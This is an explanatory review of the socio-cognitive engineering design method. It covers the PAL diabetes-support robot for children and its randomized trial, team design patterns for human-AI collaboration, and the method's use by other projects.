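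Any alert about a child's feelings also depends on software that can recognise those feelings. In the final trial, PAL's program for classifying the mood of a text worked fairly well in Dutch. In Italian it classed "OK", "ciao" and random letters as positive. In the first phase it labelled 389 of 417 Italian entries positive, compared with 43 of 461 Dutch ones. The team had trained the Italian version on text unsuited to children's vocabulary, and they judged it unusable.

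The method's linking rule produced more specific claims in PAL than in MECA. In the use case "Managing child's objectives", a health professional at work checks a child's progress. The linked requirement is that "PAL shall provide an interactive overview of the realized and active objectives". The claim is that the health professional identifies successes and delays effectively and efficiently. A researcher could test this claim by timing a few nurses as they look for successes and delays in the overview.

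The team also extended the method to handle cases where several functions may cause the same effect. In *Evaluation of PAL prototype supporting knowledge and awareness*, Looije, Sacchitelli and colleagues (2017) describe a record that links each expected effect to the functions that might produce it and the instruments that measure it. They accept that some ambiguity will remain, but designers can use the record to see where it is and choose more specific measures.

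### Three rounds of testing

In the first cycle, the team interviewed children and tested mock-ups with 55 of them at camps in Italy and the Netherlands. It then ran a one-month test with 21 children, who played the quiz with the robot in hospital and used the quiz and a diary at home. Neerincx and colleagues report that the children learned more about diabetes, liked the robot and felt more positive about diabetes tasks. In the project's own report, Looije and colleagues are more cautious. They describe the evidence that the quiz improved knowledge as mixed, and they found that most children used the app little or soon lost interest. Their usage data cover 35 children, because Dutch hospitals had also enrolled some who didn't meet the study's criteria.

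Health professionals liked the idea of PAL but found their dashboard hard to use and the goals in it poorly organised. They had already reviewed and walked through a prototype, but gave detailed criticism only once they had to work with it. MECA's designers had relied heavily on reviews and walk-throughs, so they may have missed similar faults.

At a Dutch camp in autumn 2016, all 21 children preferred the physical robot to the avatar. Those who saw the two as more alike felt closer to the avatar, and those who felt closer to it were more motivated to use the app. The team responded by making the avatar more consistent with the robot. It also wrote narrower claims for the next cycle, for example that a child will disclose more in small talk if the robot talks about itself. In an exploratory two-week test with 11 children, those who disclosed more to the avatar felt closer to it at the end,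 and those who felt closer used the system more. Disclosing may have made the children feel closer to the avatar, or children who already liked it may have confided in it more. The team added the self-disclosure function to PAL.

The second cycle tested the new version with 35 children over three to four months. They bonded with the robot and its avatar and increasingly saw them as a buddy, but most stopped using the app within weeks. Closeness had gone with more use in the two-week test, but it was not enough to keep children playing for months. The researchers also found no clear adherence to self-monitoring and no effect on quality of life. Blanson Henkemans and colleagues suggest several reasons. Developers had mostly improved the underlying software, so children who had taken part before saw little that was new, and the test ran into the summer holidays. Parents also complained of technical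 problems.

The third version was largely an attempt to keep children interested. The team showed several ideas for rewards to 22 children at another camp, who preferred earning coins to spend on things such as new backgrounds. The team added coins, a shop, more games and videos. Health professionals helped reorganise the learning goals around things that children want to do. A child who wants to sleep over at a friend's house, for instance, first has to learn to count carbohydrates and recognise high and low glucose.

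Of the 46 requirements in the new baseline, version 3.0 met 21 and version 3.5 met another 14. The remaining 11 concerned more detailed self-monitoring by the child and interactive displays of data for parents. The team left out the self-monitoring mainly because children in every cycle had disliked keeping a diary, and proposed taking the data from glucose meters and other devices instead. PAL's team thus held back some requirements because of what it learned from months of use by children, whereas MECA's team had removed none after its first review.

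### The randomized trial

In the third cycle, the team randomly assigned 24 children to three months with PAL 3.0 and 25 to a waiting list with usual care. It had planned for 60 children, but a Dutch hospital that was due to recruit about 20 closed its clinic. Onderzoek met mensen, the Dutch register of medical research with human participants, lists the outcomes the researchers chose in advance. Primary outcomes are the ones a trial is mainly judged by. In the table, F is the size of the difference between the groups relative to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if PAL had no effect.

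| Outcome after three months | Status in the register | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose regulation | Primary | No effect found |
| Diabetes knowledge | Primary | Larger gain with PAL (F = 4.17, p = 0.05) |
| Self-care score | Secondary | Larger gain with PAL (F = 6.60, p = 0.01) |
| Diabetes-related quality of life | Secondary | Better with PAL (F = 6.14, p = 0.02) |
| Parental stress | Not listed | No effect found |

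The self-care gain was larger among the younger children. The team found no significant effect on how parents and children shared responsibility, which had been a main aim of this version.

The positive results are weaker than the p-values suggest. The summaries do not give the size of the gains. The tests have 30 degrees of freedom, which implies they used data from little more than 30 of the 49 children. The groups also differed at the start, as 19 of the 24 children in the PAL group had used PAL before, compared with 9 of the 25 on the waiting list. Random assignment would produce a gap this large in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Earlier contact may have left the children in the PAL group with less to learn or made them fonder of the robot, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The families also knew which group they were in, which matters most for self-care and quality of life,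 because the children rated these themselves.

Knowledge is the more objective measure, but in the hospital study children improved only on questions they had practised. It therefore matters whether the trial's questionnaire overlapped with PAL's games, and the summaries do not include this information. Children who spent more time in the app also knew more, but this may be because keener children both use the app more and learn more.

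Children did sustain their use of PAL better than in the second cycle. In *A Cloud-based Robot System for Long-term Interaction*, Kaptein, Kiefer and colleagues report an average of 19 log-ins per child (range 1 to 55), with sessions of about 13 minutes, or roughly four hours over two and a half to three months. After the summer, both groups could use version 3.5, and the children from the waiting list used it more than the PAL group had. Blanson Henkemans and colleagues take this as a sign that version 3.5 was better. But most children on the waiting list were new to PAL, so novelty, which had worn off quickly in the second cycle, may also explain their higher use.

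Neerincx and colleagues conclude that the partnership improves a child's "diabetes-control and well-being". The quality-of-life result gives some support to the claim about well-being. The usual measure of diabetes control is HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months, and neither HbA1c nor the share of readings in the healthy range improved. A higher self-care score suggests that children were managing their treatment better, but it does not show that their glucose was under better control. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, has a more careful summary, in which PAL "partially" supported the three needs and the gains in self-care and quality of life were subjective. Longer use might still affect glucose, as the researchers hope, and a trial this small could have missed a modest effect.

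A full report would answer some of these questions. In 2021, Kaptein and colleagues listed one as forthcoming, titled *Robotic playmate to develop diabetes self-management competency and performance during childhood*. No published version under that title has been found, and the project's accounts mention no follow-up of the children after the second phase. Reviewers have had to work from summaries, and there has been some confusion. *A Systematic Review on Healthcare Artificial Intelligent Conversational Agents for Chronic Conditions* lists the quality-of-life result as "no effect" even though it gives a p-value of 0.02.

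Even a large and flawless trial of this kind would test the robot, not the method used to design it. The children in the PAL group had a robot, an app and personal goals, while the others had usual care. If PAL helped them, the reason might be the method, but it might equally be the team's skill, the close involvement of hospitals or the repeated testing that any user-centred approach would include. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare systems built by several teams for the same patients with the same budget, some teams using SCE and others a different iterative method. Blanson Henkemans and colleagues conclude that an approach such as SCE "can aid" the development of useful systems, and a single successful project is enough to support that. Neerincx and colleagues acknowledge that the case for the method needs further evidence from its use by others. The lack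 of an effect on glucose is likewise little evidence against SCE, since a team using another method might have built a robot with the same shortcoming.

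## Reusing designs and applying the method to human-AI teams

Designers who use the method spend much of their time writing down the reasons for their designs, and this work is most useful when a later project can start from those reasons. PAL, for example, built partly on the design rationale of ALIZ-E. Neerincx and colleagues thought that rationale was well explained, but it contained little about the robot's social behaviour in a form that software could reason with, and it did not tell designers how to extend it. PAL's team therefore added an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relations that people and software can both use. Designers who use the method also store team design patterns, reusable descriptions of how people and AI systems divide and coordinate a kind of task.

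### A shared vocabulary

A nurse, a psychologist and a programmer may each mean something different by "goal". In PAL's ontology, a child attains a goal by completing certain learning tasks, and gains an achievement by attaining certain goals. The software uses the same definitions, so when a child has finished the quiz and memory game tasks on measuring glucose and recognising tremors, PAL can infer that the child has gained the achievement for a sleepover. Health professionals see this progress on their dashboard in the same terms.

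A top-level model connects PAL's smaller models. Neerincx and colleagues count nine of these but describe ten, which cover learning objectives, the diabetes domain, memories of past events, agreements about data, the language of the games, emotion, teaching style, feedback, explanations and small talk. The concepts in one model do not depend directly on those in another, so the project's partners could work on the models at the same time. Another team could also reuse one model without the rest, and most are available as separate files in a standard format. PAL's designers in turn extended an existing ontology of tasks and took self-management from medical ontologies, leaving out professional diagnosis and treatment.

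Neerincx and colleagues suggest children with asthma as a next group. A robot for them could probably use the small talk model almost unchanged, but it would need a new domain model. The evidence would be harder to reuse, because feedback that helps a child learn to count carbohydrates may not help one learn to use an inhaler. The new team would have to test such claims again.

Other teams must also be able to find the stored material. In 2019, PAL's rationale and models were in SCET, a wiki that only the project's partners could open. Its successor, WiSCE, provides templates and links between the parts of a design. Neerincx was still editing the main page of TU Delft's *Wiki Socio-Cognitive Engineering* in April 2025. An earlier version of that page, TU Delft's *HOME SCE* (2022), promised a library of "validated" team and interaction design patterns.

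### What a team design pattern contains

The architect Christopher Alexander introduced design patterns in the 1970s, after noticing that common design problems tend to have similar solutions. A pattern records the core of a solution and leaves the details to each designer. Unlike a use case, it is not tied to one situation. TU Delft's *General SCE Vocabularly* asks designers to write a new pattern only for a recurring problem that no existing pattern solves.

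Van Diggelen and Johnson developed a picture language for team design patterns, in which figures of people and machines carry blocks that stand for tasks. Solid blocks are tasks that contribute directly to the team's goal, while partly transparent ones are indirect work, such as watching over a colleague. Arrows show when the team moves from one division of tasks to another. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021) gives an example in which a person does a task by hand and then passes it to a machine. The pattern includes two things that a designer who drew only the direct work could easily forget. There is a handover phase, and the person still spends some attention monitoring the machine in case they have to take over.

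In the master's thesis *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, van Stijn (2021) used SCE to write patterns for a planned system that would support people with type 2 diabetes and their doctors. Van Stijn wrote the thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and TNO, with Neerincx as a supervisor. To identify the operational demands, van Stijn read medical guidelines and early drafts of the system and interviewed four experts. The moral problems that emerged included bias in the system's predictions and the sharing of patients' data.

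The bias problem arises because type 2 diabetes progresses differently in, for example, people of Surinamese and European background. Removing ethnicity from the data could make predictions worse for the minority. But even with ethnicity included, predictions for minority patients may be less accurate if the data cover only a few of them. Correcting this usually lowers the system's average accuracy, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The table summarises one of van Stijn's solutions, the "Coactive Moral Decision-Maker".

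| Part of the pattern | Content |
|---|---|
| Normal work | The machine predicts diagnoses and checks its accuracy, both overall and for each group of patients. An AI developer is on standby. |
| Handover | If the balance between accuracy and fairness leaves limits that people have set, the machine calls the developer and explains which limit it has exceeded. |
| Decision | The developer and the machine decide together whether and how to change the model. |
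| Demands on the person | Enough trust in the machine's alerts, and enough medical and moral knowledge to decide |
| Demands on the machine | It must recognise a morally sensitive situation, explain it and support the decision. |
| Advantages | The developer can do other work, and remains accountable but has support. |
| Disadvantages | The machine may miss a sensitive situation, and its explanations may bias the developer. |

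Van Stijn also wrote a pattern in which the developer does all the monitoring. The machine then needs no moral abilities, but the developer may miss a problem because they have too much or too little to do, or may become a scapegoat. In a third pattern, the machine changes the model by itself, and people check at intervals whether it still follows their values. Designers can use the patterns to compare what each arrangement would require of people and machines.

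How to "decide together" is itself a design problem, so van Stijn added four sub-patterns for it. In one, the machine reminds the developer of what they did in similar cases. In another, it simulates every available correction and recommends one.

Six more patterns deal with consent to share data. In the simplest, the software presents the terms and the patient agrees to everything or nothing. In another, a health professional explains the terms in person and decides together with the patient. Others add a quiz to check that the patient understands the terms, or let the patient choose which data each person may see. In the most advanced, the software learns from the patient's past choices and suggests a rule when a new type of data comes up.

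### Twenty researchers judge the patterns

Van Stijn treated the patterns as a prototype whose users are designers, and claimed that they should be easy to understand, coherent, applicable elsewhere, and effective, meaning they lead to more appropriate moral decisions. To test these claims, van Stijn invited thirty researchers and developers at TNO to fill in a questionnaire, and twenty did. In about 45 minutes, they watched a video about the picture language, rated four of the bias patterns on five-point scales, and explained their ratings. Only five people completed an optional part on the data-sharing patterns, so van Stijn used the comments from that part but not the scores.

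Most respondents found the patterns easy to understand, though they rated the Coactive Moral Decision-Maker lower than the two sub-patterns they saw. Ratings for coherence and for use in other settings were mostly four or five. The most common effectiveness rating for every pattern was a neutral three.

Respondents' expertise did not correlate with how understandable they found the patterns. In their conference paper on the bias patterns, *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues take this as a sign that the patterns work across disciplines. But a moderate correlation could easily be missed in a sample of twenty, and some comments suggest otherwise. Several respondents who knew little about AI asked for concrete examples, and one described the model as "a bit of a magic black box".

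Many thought a single AI developer should not make such decisions, and wanted to involve medical experts, the developer's organisation or auditors. Interaction designers could not tell how the machine would present its information. One expert in law and ethics had so many objections that van Stijn replaced the questionnaire with a long interview. This expert argued that design should begin with laws such as European data protection rules, and leave only the ambiguous moral details to the developers.

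Respondents also disagreed about who should have the final say. Many preferred patterns that give it to a person. Van Stijn connects this preference with "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real influence over what an AI system does. Other respondents worried that these patterns depend too much on one person's judgement.

The survey measured what people thought of the patterns but did not test what happens when a team uses them. Respondents said that a pattern was easy to understand, but nobody tested their understanding, for instance by asking what the developer should do after an alert. Respondents also worked alone, although the patterns are meant to help people from different disciplines talk to one another. Van Stijn would have preferred a group exercise, but lack of time and the pandemic prevented it. All the respondents worked at TNO, where the method was largely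 developed, and may have been more open to the approach than outsiders would be. Nobody built a system with the patterns, so the survey cannot show whether they would make a system fairer. Some respondents said this made effectiveness hard to judge.

### From four cases to three patterns

Van Stijn started from one planned system. Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, looked for patterns that apply in several fields. Neerincx was one of the ten authors. At a workshop in Amsterdam in June 2022, four groups of about six people each worked on one case:

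- drones and ground robots that help firefighters search a burning factory
- software that guides an inexperienced technician through a phone repair
- long-term monitoring of wildlife with cameras and microphones
- a social robot that gives children emotional support

The groups filled in templates based on SCE. They described the people involved and their values, mapped how people and AI would interact, defined the AI's functions and listed possible good and bad effects. They completed the final template, on how to measure those effects, only if they had time left, which is odd for a method built on testable claims.

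After the workshop, van Zoelen and colleagues turned the maps into three patterns. In "AI Advisor and Human Performer", the AI suggests options and the person chooses, as when software recommends repair steps to the technician. In "AI Performer and Human Assistant", the AI works alone until it needs help. For example, a ground robot that finds a conscious victim in the factory might call a firefighter. In "AI Performer and Human Validator", the AI reports what it has found and a person corrects it. For each pattern, the researchers specified when to use it and what effects to expect, such as less mental load for the person.

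The validator pattern fits all four cases and the advisor pattern fits two, but the paper gives only one example of the assistant pattern. Van Zoelen and colleagues deliberately made the patterns abstract enough to fit more than one case, so their fit is weak evidence that they would help with a new one. A stronger test would be to compare designers working on a fifth case with and without the patterns, to see whether those who have them produce a better design or finish faster. Van Zoelen and colleagues acknowledge that few domain experts took part, so they may have overlooked practical constraints, and that nobody had yet evaluated the patterns in a working system.

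### Who else has used the method?

In 2019, Neerincx and colleagues asked for more evidence from other people's use of the method. It has been applied well beyond warships, Mars missions and diabetes care, but most of the projects described here involved Neerincx, and the rest involved colleagues at TNO or students at Delft.

*Reducing Crew Size of Future Naval Ships Using a Method Suite*, by Post, van Diggelen and colleagues, describes the naval maintenance project that comes closest to independent use of sCE, since Neerincx is not an author. But three of the four authors worked at TNO, and the fourth, Marc Grootjen, had measured task load on the frigates. The Royal Netherlands Navy wanted to cut crews by 30 to 50 per cent. The team spent two weeks observing training on patrol vessels and combined sCE with cognitive work analysis, which models what a work setting requires and allows rather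 than how people currently do the job. This analysis suited ships that take about ten years to develop and then serve for decades.

The team used this analysis to write use cases, requirements and claims for software that helps an officer manage fires, floods, damage and casualties. In one use case, a grenade hits the ship, a pump fails, and the fire and the flood both need the remaining pump capacity. The software recommends fighting the fire first because it threatens a sensor that the ship needs to defend itself, whereas the flood is contained. The officer agrees, and has a wounded mechanic treated quickly so that he can repair the pump.

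One claim is that showing the officer less detail will increase efficiency but may reduce situation awareness. MECA's published claims included no downsides of this kind. The team also adapted the method by adding cognitive work analysis to sCET, an online tool for storing the parts of a design. They built a simulator with a rudimentary interface and called the results preliminary. They do not report testing whether a smaller crew could cope.

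Astrium, the space manufacturer where Knorr worked, led the European Space Agency study described in Knorr, Neerincx and colleagues (2010), *Expert Tools to Support Crew Autonomous Operations in Complex Human Spacecraft*. The team interviewed three astronauts, derived core functions and claims, and built a demonstrator that met some of the requirements. Experienced operations staff used it in a simulated spacecraft failure, and usability experts walked through it. Both groups confirmed its basic principles and suggested improvements. Knorr and colleagues conclude that the project also validated the method, but the evaluations tested only the demonstrator. The study shows that engineers outside TNO and Delft could work with sCE, at least with Neerincx on the team.

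Neerincx co-wrote papers on two other applications. In a 2012 conference paper, Peeters, van den Bosch and colleagues used sCE to design training in which software directs the scenarios. Harbers and Neerincx later designed a virtual assistant that helps teams of Dutch railway traffic controllers balance their workload. They added methods for identifying people's values. Van Stijn reports that controllers and experts received the prototype well.

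Students at Delft learn the method by designing robots with it. One student group wrote on its project page that it used SCE because the method provides a structure and takes several stakeholders and their values into account. Another group repeated the 2019 paper's description on its page. This coursework is not independent evidence, because Neerincx works at Delft, though some of the students may later become independent users.

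### Systems that learn, and systems with no fixed purpose

Designers write requirements and claims in advance and tie them to particular use cases. This works well for a robot that plays a quiz, but it is harder when software changes after release or can respond to almost any request.

PAL's designers limited machine learning to defined functions. It estimated what a child knew and recognised feelings in diary entries, while more transparent rule-based methods handled explanations and dialogue. A designer can still write a claim about a function like "estimate the child's knowledge", whichever method the software uses. But a test result holds only for that version of the software and for users like those tested. PAL's mood classifier, for example, worked fairly well in Dutch but failed in Italian.

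Neerincx and colleagues reply that design and test cycles should continue throughout a system's life, because learning and adaptation are central to systems that combine people and AI. Post and colleagues reached a similar view by considering a ship, whose crew and equipment change during training, after damage, at its midlife refit and when the navy sells it. Van Stijn's pattern for an autonomous machine also builds repeated checks into the design.

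This works well for gradual change, but it is expensive. PAL completed three cycles in four years, and a team whose supplier updates its AI model every few months could not repeat a hospital trial after each update. The team would also need quicker tests, and funding for them after the research project ends. The links between functions and claims would at least help the team decide what to retest.

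Further design cycles help less with general-purpose systems. In a hypothetical example, a later team lets a language model handle the robot's small talk. PAL's small talk model has a few parts, such as openings, prompts and disclosures with a set level of intimacy. A language model could also answer a child who asks how much insulin to take, even if no use case mentions the question. The designers could require the robot to refer such questions to a nurse or parent, and test whether it does, but only once someone has thought of the situation. Cognitive work analysis might reveal some of the missing situations because it does not start from particular events, but it could not list everything a child might ask.

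Some methods that other researchers have proposed for specifying language-model systems resemble parts of SCE. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) argues that ordinary software processes support iteration but do not directly solve problems such as specifying how an agent should reason or detecting when its performance gets worse. In CARE, subject experts and developers work with AI helpers to write reusable specifications in fixed stages, instead of adjusting prompts as problems appear. *Reframing Conversational Design in HRI* (2026) presents a tool for designing robot conversations. The tool records each version of a prompt and the designer's reasons, and helps designers turn comments on a conversation into prompt changes.

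Both ideas would fit into SCE's design rationale. A team could store each prompt with the requirement it serves and retest the linked claims whenever the prompt or the model changes. It would also have to test some situations that aren't linked to the change, because rewording a prompt to make a robot friendlier can also alter its answers about insulin.
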